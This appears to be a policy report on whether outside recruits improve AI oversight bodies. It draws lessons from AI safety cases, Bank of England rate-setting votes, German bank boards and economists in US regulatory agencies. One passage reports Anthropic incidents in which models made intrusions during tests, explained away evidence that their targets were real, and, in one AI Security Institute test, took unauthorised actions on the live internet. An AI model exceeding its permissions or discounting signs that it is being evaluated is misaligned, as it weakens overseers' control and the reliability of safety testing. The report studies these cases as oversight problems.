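In September 2026, after its own incidents, OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases for training its models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain advanced training runs. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face. OpenAI was then still developing a framework for these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, use by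 staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

These reviews lack an important part of nuclear practice, where an operator writes its safety case for an outside regulator that can refuse a licence. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, so the people who judge a model's safety belong to the organisation that built it. A nuclear specialist on that committee could recognise a weak argument for safety, but would have no outside authority to appeal to.

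### Do these methods transfer to AI?

Safety engineers have criticised AI researchers for borrowing their field's vocabulary without its discipline. Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and her colleague Myers West call this "safety revisionism". Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is mainly about military uses and critical infrastructure. It argues that AI developers have redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) so loosely that passing such a test no longer means that a system meets an accepted standard.

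Their more basic complaint is that nobody has settled how much risk the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which is similar to the risks of ordinary life. He also proposed a design target far below that limit. He held that in a democracy experts should measure a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it. On this view, an AI company that sets its own risk threshold and then reports meeting it has made a decision that belongs to the public. Recruits from nuclear safety would not fix this by themselves, since they are experts too, but they would be more likely to notice that no publicly set threshold existed.

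Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, object that most published safety cases for AI begin when a model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. They want an AI safety case to start before training, with choices about data and design, and continue until the developer retires the model. Dobbe returned to the broader criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*.

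Critics usually reply that these methods depend on things AI lacks, above all a record of past failures and a design that stays the same. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods, including mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly, to work poorly on systems so complex and unpredictable.

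Rare catastrophes are a particular problem for British safety law, which requires the people responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the harm to weigh against that effort would seem infinite. They think the legal principle eases the difficulty, but it is hard to see how, since no finite effort is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

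Another objection, made by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that the safety case format harms the reasoning of the people who use it, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers know this danger well and call it "paper safety", meaning documents that exist to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence gathered during development, so the criticism applies to bad ones.

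The lack of failure data is less of an obstacle for small, frequent failures than for catastrophes, because developers can run a model many thousands of times. If testers see no failure in *n* independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 30,000 clean runs would support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's first search found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But that figure would be a poor guide to the next model, because it covers several models and one shared mistake in the set-up, and the search missed another case. A count of clean runs also means little if the tests do not resemble real use.

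So the two sides are partly arguing about different methods. Engineers need failure rates to calculate the probability of an accident with a fault tree, but not to keep a log of hazards, check that two organisations have understood each other, or ask whether a test result supports the claim based on it. The safety engineers have the better case on the tasks that don't require failure rates, and an oversight body could use their skills now. Their critics are more convincing when they object to precise probabilities of disaster, which a recruit from the nuclear industry should not expect to supply.

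Anthropic's incidents involved both kinds of problem. Ordinary engineering discipline should have caught the open connection. It helps much less with a model that explains away the evidence that its targets are real, and Anthropic needed machine learning specialists to discover this behaviour, partly by examining activity inside the models. A sealed network would not always be the solution either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

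## Do outside members change how central bank boards decide?

AI oversight bodies rarely publish which member reached which conclusion, so researchers can seldom check whether a recruit from another field formed an independent view. Central banks are easier to study. In many countries a committee sets the interest rate, and at the Bank of England its members vote repeatedly, by name, on what the rate should be. The record shows when outside members disagreed with the bank's executives, whether they voted for a higher or lower rate, and how long after joining they did so.

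Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and tends to hold prices down, but also reduces output and jobs somewhat. Economists call a member who leans towards higher rates a *hawk* and one who leans towards lower rates a *dove*. The British inflation target has been 2 per cent since 2004, and the Bank treats inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it, so all the members are supposed to have the same goal.

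### The Bank of England's committee

Most of the studies cover the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee between 1997 and 2009, when it had nine members. Five were *internal members*, who were full-time executives: the governor, two deputy governors, the chief economist and the head of markets. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appointed the other four, the *external members*, for three-year terms. Most of them worked part-time, and none had executive duties. The Bank said it included them to gain "thinking and expertise in addition to that gained inside the Bank" (quoted in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014).

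All nine received the same staff briefings. At each monthly meeting they discussed the economy and then gave their views in turn, with a deputy governor first and the governor last. The governor proposed a rate that he expected most members to accept, and the others agreed or named a different one. A hesitant newcomer could easily have followed senior colleagues, but at least one member dissented in 64 per cent of the 142 meetings that Hansen and colleagues studied, and votes of five to four were not unusual.

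The external members did not vote as a bloc. In April 2008, six members voted to cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The other three were all external members, but David Blanchflower wanted a cut of half a point while Tim Besley and Andrew Sentance wanted none, according to the investment blog Money Moves Markets.

### Telling a leaning from a judgement

Two central bank board members may vote differently because they fear different mistakes or because they read the economy differently. Members of an AI oversight panel can disagree for the same two reasons. A recruit who is simply more cautious than the insiders shifts the panel's balance but adds no new information unless they also notice something the insiders missed.

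Hansen and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They treat each meeting as a choice between a higher and a lower rate, one of which suits the state of the economy, which nobody observes directly. All members see the same public evidence, and each also forms a private assessment, which equals the true state plus a random error. A member whose errors are usually small is precise. Each member also has a leaning, which determines how much evidence the member needs to vote for the higher rate.

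Leanings and precision affect votes differently. A hawk votes for the higher rate more often than a dove does, whether or not that rate is right. A more precise member votes for the higher rate more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong than a less precise member does. The table shows how four imaginary members from the paper would vote under the model's rule when the public evidence favours neither rate.

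| Member | Votes for the higher rate when it is right | Votes for the higher rate when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 90% | 24% |
| Dove | 76% | 10% |
| Neutral, more precise | 89% | 11% |
| Neutral, less precise | 80% | 20% |

To apply this to real votes, the researchers needed some idea of which rate was right. They used a Reuters survey of 30 to 50 financial economists and prices from the options market to gauge the public evidence before each meeting. They then found the leanings and precisions that made the whole voting record most likely. Individual members had cast too few votes for separate estimates, so the researchers estimated one pair of values for internal members and another for externals.

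### What the external members added

Internal members appeared more precise than external ones. On a scale where the two states of the economy are one unit apart, the typical error was 0.39 for an internal member and 0.54 for an external one. The difference is statistically significant, but its likely range is 0.02 to 0.30, so it could be very small.

The externals also looked more dovish, but this depends on what is assumed about how members vote. If members back the rate they think best, the externals' leaning was 0.34 and the internals' 0.65, where 0.5 is neutral and lower is more dovish. If members vote strategically, considering only the cases in which their own vote would be decisive, the leanings were 0.51 and 0.54. The first assumption was slightly better at predicting votes left out of the estimation.

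Hansen and colleagues then simulated different kinds of committee, again with public evidence that favoured neither rate. A single internal member chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and a committee of five about 99 per cent. Going from five internal members to nine added only one to three percentage points. Nine external members were right 95 per cent of the time. A committee of neutral non-experts, with a typical error of 1, needed about 30 members to match five internal members.

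The economist Alan Blinder had argued that external members could still be useful by moderating the internals' hawkishness. In the simulations, this was true only in some meetings. When the public evidence favoured the higher rate, the internals followed it too readily, and large committees of externals did just as well. When it favoured the lower rate, the externals followed it too readily, and the internals' advantage grew. Over many meetings, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Hansen and colleagues conclude that a fairly small committee of well-informed internal members performs very well, and that the case for externals needs more careful thought.

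That conclusion is weaker evidence against outside recruitment than it seems, because the model assumes that members' errors are independent once the true state of the economy is taken into account. It therefore omits the correlation that limits a panel's effective number of judges. The method also does not compare votes with later inflation. It infers the right answer partly from the votes, so if the internal members all relied on the same faulty forecast, it would tend to treat their shared mistake as correct. An external member who recognized that the forecast was faulty would then look imprecise.

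Some members may look precise in the 2014 model only because they follow a majority that is usually correct, which adds no information. *Delayed Doves* (Hansen and McMahon, 2008) reports that Eddie George, governor until 2003, always voted with the majority, whatever his initial view.

A small shared fault would be enough to change the ranking. If something misled all the internals together in one out of 20 uncertain meetings, five internals would be right about 0.95 × 0.99 = 94 per cent of the time, slightly less often than nine externals who avoided the error. Nobody has measured how often this happened, and the externals may have had a shared fault too. Under the committee's actual rules, four externals could never outvote five united internals, so they could have corrected such an error only by persuading at least one internal.

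The simulations do not measure persuasion either. Removing a member from a simulated vote does not change what the others believe, whereas a real external member may change colleagues' minds before they vote. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this, and that external members may add kinds of diversity their model leaves out. They also find that members' assessments still differed after long discussion, which suggests that a committee where everyone votes has an advantage over a single decision-maker with advisers. An AI oversight body that lets outside recruits speak but gives them no formal say could lose information for the same reason.

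The internals' advantage may come more from the job than from the person. Six of the 13 internal members had never worked in a central bank before their appointment, while one external, Charles Goodhart, had. When the researchers regrouped everyone by past career, the gap in precision barely changed, so internals who were new to central banking seem to have judged about as well as Goodhart. That comparison depends on one person, so it is only suggestive. But Hansen and colleagues plausibly suggest that externals are at a disadvantage because they work part-time and have less control over what the staff analyse. A biologist who visits an AI institute two days a week, and cannot ask its engineers to run a test, would be at a similar disadvantage.

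### Why external members dissent later

If newcomers defer to their colleagues, their votes should start close to the majority and move away as they gain confidence. Hansen and McMahon found a very similar pattern in *Delayed Doves*, which covers 25 members over 122 meetings up to August 2007. In their first year, external and internal members voted for the same rates on average. After that, the externals voted for rates about 0.06 percentage points lower, while the internals did not change.

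The shift is larger than it looks because members normally vote in steps of a quarter of a point. If the rate a member privately prefers were 0.06 points lower, the member would vote a full step lower about a quarter of the time. The estimate was smaller but still present when the researchers compared members with their own earlier votes, which rules out the possibility that the externals who stayed longest were simply more dovish.

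Hansen and McMahon did not accept the obvious explanation for the drift, that new externals kept their doubts to themselves. In their model, sensible members who share a goal and start in agreement never drift apart, even if one is much less sure than the other. The unsure member does best by voicing a tentative view and letting colleagues give it little weight. The drift therefore meant that one group was not behaving ideally, but they could not tell from the votes which one. The internals might have been too rigid.

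They also tested whether externals were thinking about their careers. Academics with secure jobs to return to have less need to impress a future employer, yet their votes shifted as much as those of other externals. A second test used a change in reappointment prospects. In January 2000 Willem Buiter, an external member, published a letter arguing against reappointing externals, and the Chancellor reappointed none until February 2003. The externals' votes drifted the same way whether or not they could expect a second term.

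Eight years later the same researchers proposed a different cause. In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2016) argue that new members vote for higher rates to show the public that they are tough on inflation. If people believe them, they expect lower inflation, which makes inflation easier to control. Once members have established this reputation, they can vote as they prefer.

The 2016 study extends the record to March 2009 and estimates how sure members had to be that the higher rate was right before they would vote for it. It gives this threshold as odds, which the table converts into probabilities.

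| Members | First 18 meetings | Later meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 15% | 44% |
| External | 59% | 88% |
| All | 47% | 76% |

Both groups became more reluctant to vote for high rates, by about 29 percentage points each. Deference to the internals would not explain why the internals changed too. The internals' votes changed less than the externals' because members with precise assessments rarely face a case close enough for the threshold to matter. The table also suggests that the externals differed from the internals from the start, even though the two groups' early votes looked much the same.

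Members did not become better judges with time, since the typical error was 0.40 for newcomers and 0.41 for veterans. But veterans were 16 percentage points more likely to dissent. Members' toughness early in their terms seems to have helped the committee. In simulations of 60 meetings, a committee whose members started out tough made 4.0 errors on average, compared with 6.3 for one whose members did not, mainly because the early toughness brought the dovish externals closer to neutral.

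Hansen and McMahon thought early conformity was unlikely to be the main cause, although other researchers had concluded that it was for regional presidents at the US Federal Reserve. The American committee has a strong custom of supporting its chair, while the Bank of England tells members to vote for what they think best. The regional presidents also changed near the end of their time in office, whereas British members changed early. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2011, Hansen and McMahon also rejected a wish to please colleagues as the motive.

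These are good reasons to doubt that deference explains most of the delay, but the method would miss one kind of deference. The model treats whatever members tell one another before the vote as shared evidence, so if a newcomer deferred to the chief economist after hearing them speak and dropped a private doubt, the model would class the change as learning.

Researchers also disagree about when internal and external members start to vote differently. Berk (2011), in *The dynamic voting patterns of the Bank of England's MPC*, found that they differed only in the last year of the externals' three-year terms. If even part of this delay came from deference, outside recruits on short contracts, such as the 24-month terms on which the UK's AI Security Institute has appointed senior staff, might leave before they were willing to dissent.

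Signalling could also occur in AI oversight. Hansen and McMahon suggest that new financial regulators may act tough early to discourage banks from taking risks, which would let the regulators be gentler later. A new AI regulator has a similar reason to be strict with the first few developers it reviews. Strict early decisions by an outside recruit would therefore be poor evidence that the recruit has an independent view of the models.

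### Who holds the extreme views?

Tim Besley, one of the April 2008 dissenters, had already co-written a study of the committee. In *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, Besley, Meads and Surico (2007) analysed 971 votes by 19 members who had each served at least two years. They estimated how strongly each member's vote responded to the Bank's forecasts of inflation two years ahead and of spare capacity in the economy one year ahead.

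The members differed in the interest rate they would choose when inflation was on target and in how gradually they changed their votes. But they responded to the inflation forecast in much the same way, whether they were internal or external and whether or not they had worked at a university or the Treasury. Most other comparisons between these groups also showed no clear difference. The exceptions were that former Treasury staff had a different baseline rate and that academics responded differently to the forecast of spare capacity.

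One would expect this of experts who work from the same cues. The Bank's staff and all the members took part in producing the forecast, so an error in it would have pushed nearly everyone's vote in the same direction.

Besley and colleagues also found that after the committee changed the rate, dissenters tended to move towards the majority at the next meeting. The effect was highly statistically significant but small compared with the influence of a member's own previous vote. The shift could reflect either deference or a reasonable response to new information.

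Sylvester Eijffinger and his colleagues Mahieu and Raes took a simpler approach, which they summarise in a column for VoxEU. They placed every member on a line from dove to hawk using only their votes. They found that the externals were neither more hawkish nor more dovish than the internals on average, but that externals, including Blanchflower, Besley and Sentance, held the extreme positions at both ends. The internals were mostly in the middle.

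In this analysis too, careers did not simply predict votes, although the few members from industry leaned towards higher rates. Former academics differed from one another in their views far more than people who had worked at the Bank did, perhaps because universities reward strong opinions and central banks encourage a shared one. The VoxEU column recommends having enough academics on a committee meant to have a wide range of views.

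The finding that externals do not lean either way conflicts with the two studies by Hansen and McMahon that found them more dovish. The samples differ, since the dove-to-hawk ranking includes members who joined after 2009, and a few strong hawks among the externals can offset several mild doves. For AI oversight, the spread matters more than the average. If outside recruits disagree with the insiders in opposite directions, averaging their views may leave the panel's conclusion almost unchanged, but the panel can still learn from the disagreement that its conclusion is uncertain. A wide spread does not show good judgement, because the ranking measures how far apart members stood, not how often they were right.

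Whoever appoints the outsiders can choose them for their leanings. *From doves to hawks* (Hix, Hoyland and Vivyan, 2007) compared departing members with their successors and found evidence that the committee's make-up complemented the government's tax and spending policies. A minister or company that picks a panel's outside members could also select them for their leanings, even if they all came from different professions.

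### Does the mix of professions matter?

Studies of several countries find that board members from different professions differ, mostly in what they seem to want. *The Educational and Professional Background of Central Bankers* (Göhlmann and Vaubel, 2005) reports that former central bank staff, bankers and businesspeople were the most averse to inflation, while former trade unionists and politicians seemed the most willing to accept it. Inflation was also lower where the middle-ranking member of the council had studied business instead of economics, although the results for education were less reliable.

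Göhlmann and Vaubel used data from the euro area and 11 countries since 1973. They assumed that a central bank can control inflation, so they treated the inflation rate as a measure of what its council prefers. This method can't distinguish preferences from mistakes, so a council that wanted low inflation but misread the economy would appear to have wanted high inflation. Countries that already dislike inflation may also appoint more bankers, in which case the appointments result from the policy rather than cause it.

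In *On the Performance of Monetary Policy Committees*, Farvaque, Stanek and Vigeant (2013) tried to measure the performance of nine central banks from 1999 to 2010, including those of the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area. They scored each bank on how steady inflation and economic growth were, compared with the others in the sample. A bank did well if no other bank, or combination of banks, had been steadier on both measures. This method avoids having to decide how much steadier growth is worth relative to steadier inflation.

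Boards with more academics, central bankers and people from the financial sector performed better. Larger boards did too, except during the financial crisis. There was no difference in the academics' performance during the crisis, and Farvaque and colleagues say that members from finance missed a chance to show their expertise. They also cite Erhard and colleagues, who found that inflation strayed further from its trend in countries whose committees had fewer than five members, but that having more than five brought no further improvement. That agrees with the British simulations, which used quite different data.

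A steady economy may owe more to luck or to the country's exports than to the nine or so people who set its interest rate. The comparison also covers only nine central banks, so it is hard to separate the effect of having academics on the board from the other differences between, say, Sweden and Japan.

People in the same profession may also differ because of what they have lived through. Madeira (2025), in *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions*, collected biographies of central bank governors and board members in over 200 countries. Madeira used the growth and inflation each person had experienced to calculate what that person would probably forecast. These forecasts helped explain the interest rates central banks set, even after allowing for the current state of the economy, although less so in advanced economies.

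This suggests that members of the same profession can differ because of what they have lived through. Two economists who grew up under different inflation rates may read the same figures differently. An AI researcher who began work in 2020 has seen little but rapid progress, while one who began in 1985 remembers promises that failed. Hiring both might reduce their shared errors without recruiting from another field. However, Madeira's evidence concerns interest rates and does not establish that a mixture of experiences makes decisions more accurate.

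### Outsiders to the bank, but not to economics

Few of the British external members came from outside economics. Hansen and McMahon point out that Charles Bean and Stephen Nickell were both economics professors at the London School of Economics before they joined the committee, Bean as an internal member and Nickell as an external. The Bank said that every member had expertise in economics and monetary policy. Richard Lambert, a former editor of the *Financial Times*, was about as far from the profession as any external member of that period.

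Central bankers from different countries can also belong to the same profession. *Solidifying Consensus* (Heidebrecht, 2018) examined the expertise of central bankers in the euro area and linked its composition to a consensus about economic policy.

An economist from a university who joins the Bank of England therefore resembles a machine-learning professor who joins an AI institute after a career outside the big laboratories. The British studies are good evidence about that kind of appointment. They suggest that it widens the range of opinion but offer little sign that it improves decisions. A toxicologist or an air accident investigator would differ from the insiders in training as well as employer, so the British results may not apply. Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference in precision or leaning between members from universities and those from business, but there were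 only 27 members, and nearly all could read the same economic model.

Votes on interest rates are also frequent and reversible. A committee that sets the rate a quarter of a point too high can correct it a month later. An AI oversight body may review only a handful of major models a year, and it cannot take back a model once a developer has published the weights. A missed warning may therefore matter more than the average error, and none of the interest-rate studies measures how often an external member prevented a disaster.

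### What weak competence cost German banks

German banks provide evidence about boards whose members had backgrounds less related to the field they oversaw. A German company has a supervisory board, which monitors the executives but does not run the business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, state-owned banks filled many seats on these boards with politicians and officials.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks, 13 of them state-owned. The table gives the share of the owners' representatives with each kind of experience and leaves out the seats that the law reserves for workers.

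| Experience | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Has worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Has worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Has worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |

From the start of 2007 to September 2008, the state-owned banks lost about three times as much as the private ones, relative to their size. Among the 25 banks with usable figures, Hau and Thum found that those whose boards had more financial experience on average had smaller losses. They report that losses were 46 per cent lower when average experience was one standard deviation higher, but because the calculation uses logarithms, the exact figure is closer to 37 per cent.

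Education and general management experience showed no significant link with losses, although the sample of 25 banks was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It was also too small to show which kind of financial experience mattered most.

Causation could run the other way, since an executive who plans to take large risks might prefer a board that will not understand them. Hau and Thum therefore looked only at differences in competence that came from state ownership and political appointments, which a bank's executives cannot control, and still found the link with losses. But this test works only if state ownership affected losses through the board alone. State-owned banks also had a history of poor returns and rescues by their public owners, which may have encouraged risky lending whoever sat on the board.

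For AI oversight, the German evidence is a reason to be wary of board members who cannot follow the technical argument. But most of the politicians on those boards also lacked specialist knowledge of risk, which a nuclear safety engineer has. Even on the private banks' boards, nearly two thirds of the owners' representatives had never worked in a bank. That fits a board on which some members know the field well enough to challenge the executives and the others bring something else.

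Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, found that the competence of German bank boards had improved only slightly since the crisis, despite new legislation, and that public banks still lagged behind. They recommend that bank supervisors measure, track and report the competence of every board. An AI regulator could do the same for the boards of AI developers, but it would first have to decide which experience counts, and it would have no record of past losses to show which kinds have helped.

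## What happens to economists in agencies run by other professions?

The Bank of England's external members came from outside the bank, but nearly all shared its executives' profession. Economists in American health, safety and communications agencies, by contrast, had permanent government jobs, but lawyers, engineers and scientists ran most of the offices around them. An air-safety specialist in an institute full of machine-learning engineers would be in much the same position.

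Most of these agencies hired economists because presidents have, since 1981, ordered them to carry out a *benefit-cost analysis* of each major regulation. The analysis estimates the rule's benefits and costs, as far as possible in money. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews it and can send the rule back. The table shows how few economists these agencies had in 2007 and 2008. Its figures come from *The Role of Economists in the Federal Regulatory Process* (Williams, 2008), by Richard Williams, an economist who had spent 27 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

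| Agency | Economists | Employees per economist |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | 70 | 16 |
| Federal Communications Commission | 60 | 30 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 9 | 44 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 200 | 91 |
| Department of Agriculture | 220 | 472 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 20 | 500 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 10 | 15,945 |

The last figure overstates how outnumbered the economists were, because most Homeland Security staff guard borders or screen passengers and play no part in writing rules.

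### How much influence the economists thought they had

For *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, Williams (2008) interviewed senior economists from seven agencies and departments, usually for more than an hour. He asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how much influence economic analysis had on their agency's regulations and how much it should have.

The 12 economists rated actual influence between 2 and 10, with an average of about 5. Eleven wanted more, and the other rated both actual and ideal influence at 10. One economist rated actual influence at 2 and thought it should be 10, which was the widest gap. Nobody thought it should be below 5.

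Williams admits that any specialist might say the same, and the sample was not random. The variation between agencies is more informative than the average. Economists with similar training did similar work under the same presidential order, but by their own account they had almost no influence in one agency and a great deal in another.

Officials had given a more positive account a decade earlier, in a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which Williams reproduces. They said that, of 20 economic analyses, agencies had used ten to help identify the most cost-effective approach and several others to settle details such as which businesses a rule would cover. Agencies had used only two to defend or document a decision, and one had played no part.

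### Pressure to support a decision already made

Most of the economists Williams interviewed acknowledged some pressure to make the analysis fit a decision managers had already made, and all of them called it subtle. One had never seen anyone rewarded for an analysis that suggested less regulation. Another said you "do everything you can to bump up benefits".

In the 1990s, when Williams worked at the FDA, the agency was preparing a rule on seafood safety. According to Williams, the official drafting it told him that its main purpose was to stop Congress from moving the seafood programme to the Department of Agriculture. His team found that the rule's costs were about ten times its benefits. One Friday he was told not to come back to work unless he agreed to change the figures.

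Williams had no other job, and he gave in. The office responsible for the rule dictated lower cost estimates, although he kept his own best estimate in the document as an upper limit. Senior managers asked two scientists to estimate the benefits. One was about to retire, and the other came from another agency and did not know the details of the rule. They estimated that the rule would prevent half of all illnesses from seafood, which Williams says did not happen. When reviewers at OMB doubted the numbers, the White House told them to back off.

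If Williams's account is right, which the managers might dispute, he still believed his original estimate while the published analysis presented the managers' view with the authority of the economics staff. Anyone who read the analysis as a second opinion would have counted the managers' opinion twice, the same error that makes deference harmful on a panel. An oversight body can therefore lose the benefit of a recruit's judgement even if the recruit never changes their mind.

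The economists also described less visible losses. One said that people soon learned not to raise new ideas, because colleagues would shoot them down. Another admitted to neglecting the uncertainty in the estimates because "the last thing the lawyers want to hear" was that the economists were unsure. That is a bad habit for a minority profession, since the uncertainty in an estimate may be the most useful thing it has to report. In an earlier study that Williams cites, an economist at the food inspection service described colleagues who sat on a couch during the most important meetings while everyone else sat at the table.

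Some managers apparently saw no need for economic expertise. One economist thought they accepted that they didn't know chemistry or toxicology but considered economics "common sense". A psychologist or sociologist in an AI institute could easily face the same attitude, though a virologist probably would not.

Williams also concluded from the interviews that an agency needs a sufficient core of economists, because a few isolated ones find it extremely difficult to resist pressure. This is a problem for this report's earlier calculation, which favoured spreading a few recruits over many professions. It assumed that each recruit reports an honest view, and a lone recruit may be the least able to do so.

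### Three ways to place a minority profession

Researchers who study these agencies distinguish three arrangements. In *divisional placement*, as at the Department of Energy, economists work inside the offices that write the rules and usually answer to those offices' managers. In *functional placement*, as at the Federal Trade Commission, they work in their own unit under other economists. In *hybrid placement*, as at the Environmental Protection Agency, economists work in the rule-writing offices and a central economics office checks their work. These examples come from *Agency Economists* (2019), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

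Much of the theory concerns what reaches the head of an agency. *Reorganization of Economists at the FCC* (Ellig, Leighton and McHenry, 2025) describes a 1986 model by the political scientist Thomas Hammond. A foreign ministry, for example, might have political and economic officers abroad. If the ministry organises them by region, both report to one regional supervisor, who settles their disagreements, and the minister may never hear of those disputes. If it organises them by profession, a serious disagreement goes up to the minister.

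Froeb, Pautler and Röller made a similar argument about competition authorities in 2009, which Ellig and colleagues also recount. A joint recommendation contains less information than the separate views behind it. Suppose an agency must decide whether to block a merger. In one case, its lawyers and economists think the evidence is evenly balanced. In another, the lawyers are almost sure the merger is harmful and the economists are almost sure it is harmless. A joint memo might recommend the same compromise in both cases, although in the second the head of the agency ought to find out why the two professions reached opposite conclusions.

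Froeb and his co-authors acknowledge that divisional placement also has an advantage. Economists who sit beside the rule-writers hear about a rule while it is still a vague plan, and they know which details matter. A separate office may not hear of it until the agency has committed itself. Tim Brennan, an economist who had worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), called this danger "Siberia risk" in the Technology Policy Institute's *Bolstering Economics at the FCC* (2017). He preferred to leave the economists in their bureaus but have each bureau's chief economist report to the chief economist of the whole agency. He also objected to the way the FCC's lawyers had once picked its outside economic consultants, which he thought signaled to the staff economists that they did not matter.

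### Does separation improve the analysis?

Shapiro and Stanley (2016) tried to measure the difference in *Economists in the Bureaucracy*, using scores that researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center had given to 108 major regulations from 2008 to 2012. The agency's analysis of each regulation could earn up to 60 points for how openly the agency presented it, how well it measured costs and benefits, and how much it affected the proposed rule.

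Agencies that relied entirely on economists in the rule-writing offices averaged 26.55 points. Those with economists both there and in a separate departmental office averaged 30.44, and those that relied on a separate office averaged 30.52. The differences are not statistically significant with so few agencies. If they are real, the gain comes from having some economists outside the rule-writing office, and moving the rest out adds almost nothing.

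Jerry Ellig and Catherine Konieczny carried out a larger study in 2019, described in an article for the political science website Good Authority. It covered 229 economically significant regulations from 15 government departments, in two samples spanning 2000 to 2009 and 2008 to 2013. Two separate teams had already scored the quality of the analyses for these regulations, using criteria based on OMB's guidance. Ellig and Konieczny controlled for the number of economists in each department, its regulatory workload, and whether a law or court had imposed a deadline, among other things. Analyses tended to be better where the agency grouped its economists together. The study found no statistical support for the concern that economists grouped this way lose influence.

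The first finding is plausible, but the sample of 229 regulations makes it look firmer than it is. An agency's economists usually keep the same place in the organization from one rule to the next, so the comparison is between agencies, and there are far fewer of those. Leaders who value economics may also be more likely both to give economists their own office and to insist on good work from them. If so, the leaders' attitude would explain part of the link between separate offices and better analysis.

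The finding on influence is weaker still, because failing to detect a loss does not show that there was none. Williams had already argued that outsiders could probably never observe the internal deliberations where economists do or don't change a rule. Separation could also have two effects that cancel out, if economists in their own office speak more freely but join the process later.

For *Structure and Process* (2017), Stuart Shapiro interviewed 16 people who worked on benefit-cost analysis and 16 who worked on environmental impact assessment. Between them they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. The interviews suggest that more independent analysts could more easily challenge the decision their agency preferred. But agencies consulted them later, and their distance may have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture. Both professions still clearly preferred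 independence.

One economist quoted by Shapiro and Stanley said that as long as the office that writes the rules also writes economists' performance appraisals, it will get the results it wants without asking, because "people aren't stupid". Others they quoted complained that they joined the process too late, and one described an "ongoing campaign" to be involved when a decision began to take shape.

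Ellig reviewed this research in a report for ACUS, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agency Economists* (2019) summarises his findings. He concluded that when agencies choose a structure, they often have to trade the quality and objectivity of the analysis against how much attention it gets. Functional or hybrid placement might produce more thorough and objective work. But reorganising an agency is expensive, so he thought it was perhaps worth doing only where the existing structure consistently fails.

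In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Economic Analysis by Reorganizing Agencies' Economists*, Ellig says that theory, earlier studies and his own interviews in eight agencies "tell a consistent story". They do, but the sources overlap too much to count as four or five independent findings. Ellig also did the statistical study, and some of the published interviews came from Shapiro, whose work with Stanley was part of the same larger project. ACUS declined to recommend any of the three structures.

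### The trade, securities and communications commissions

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has kept its economists in a separate bureau for most of its history. They send their own memos to the commissioners, alongside the lawyers'. In 2015 the agency's inspector general reported that almost everyone interviewed thought the separate bureau helped provide unbiased analysis.

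Having a separate bureau has not guaranteed economists influence at the FTC. At the end of the 1960s, outside reviewers remarked on how little effect the agency's economists had on its decisions. The economists' position strengthened in the 1970s, and much more so in the early 1980s. In *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics*, Pautler (2015), a former deputy director of the bureau, also describes the strength of its functions as changing over time. The bureau was a separate unit throughout those decades, so something other than separation must explain the change.

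*Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright* (Wright, 2015) describes how even an independent economist can give in to pressure from lawyers. Wright, an economist and lawyer who was then an FTC commissioner, noted that one or two economists typically sign the economic memo on a case, while six to twelve lawyers may sign the legal one. An economist who disagrees must therefore argue with most of a legal team and its managers. The same lawyers may also decide whom to include in later cases.

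The result, in Wright's experience, was the "compromise recommendation". An economist would report honestly that a merger was unlikely to harm competition, but then recommend a settlement rather than going to court, even though the law allows a settlement only when the FTC has reason to believe that harm is likely.

Wright thought that this influence did not affect most recommendations, and he did not count the ones it did affect. He also wanted the FTC to double its number of economists, so he had a reason to stress the problem. The mechanism is still plausible, and nobody could detect it by checking the economists' models. Among other things, he suggested requiring both professions to say whether a merger was harmful before anyone discussed a settlement.

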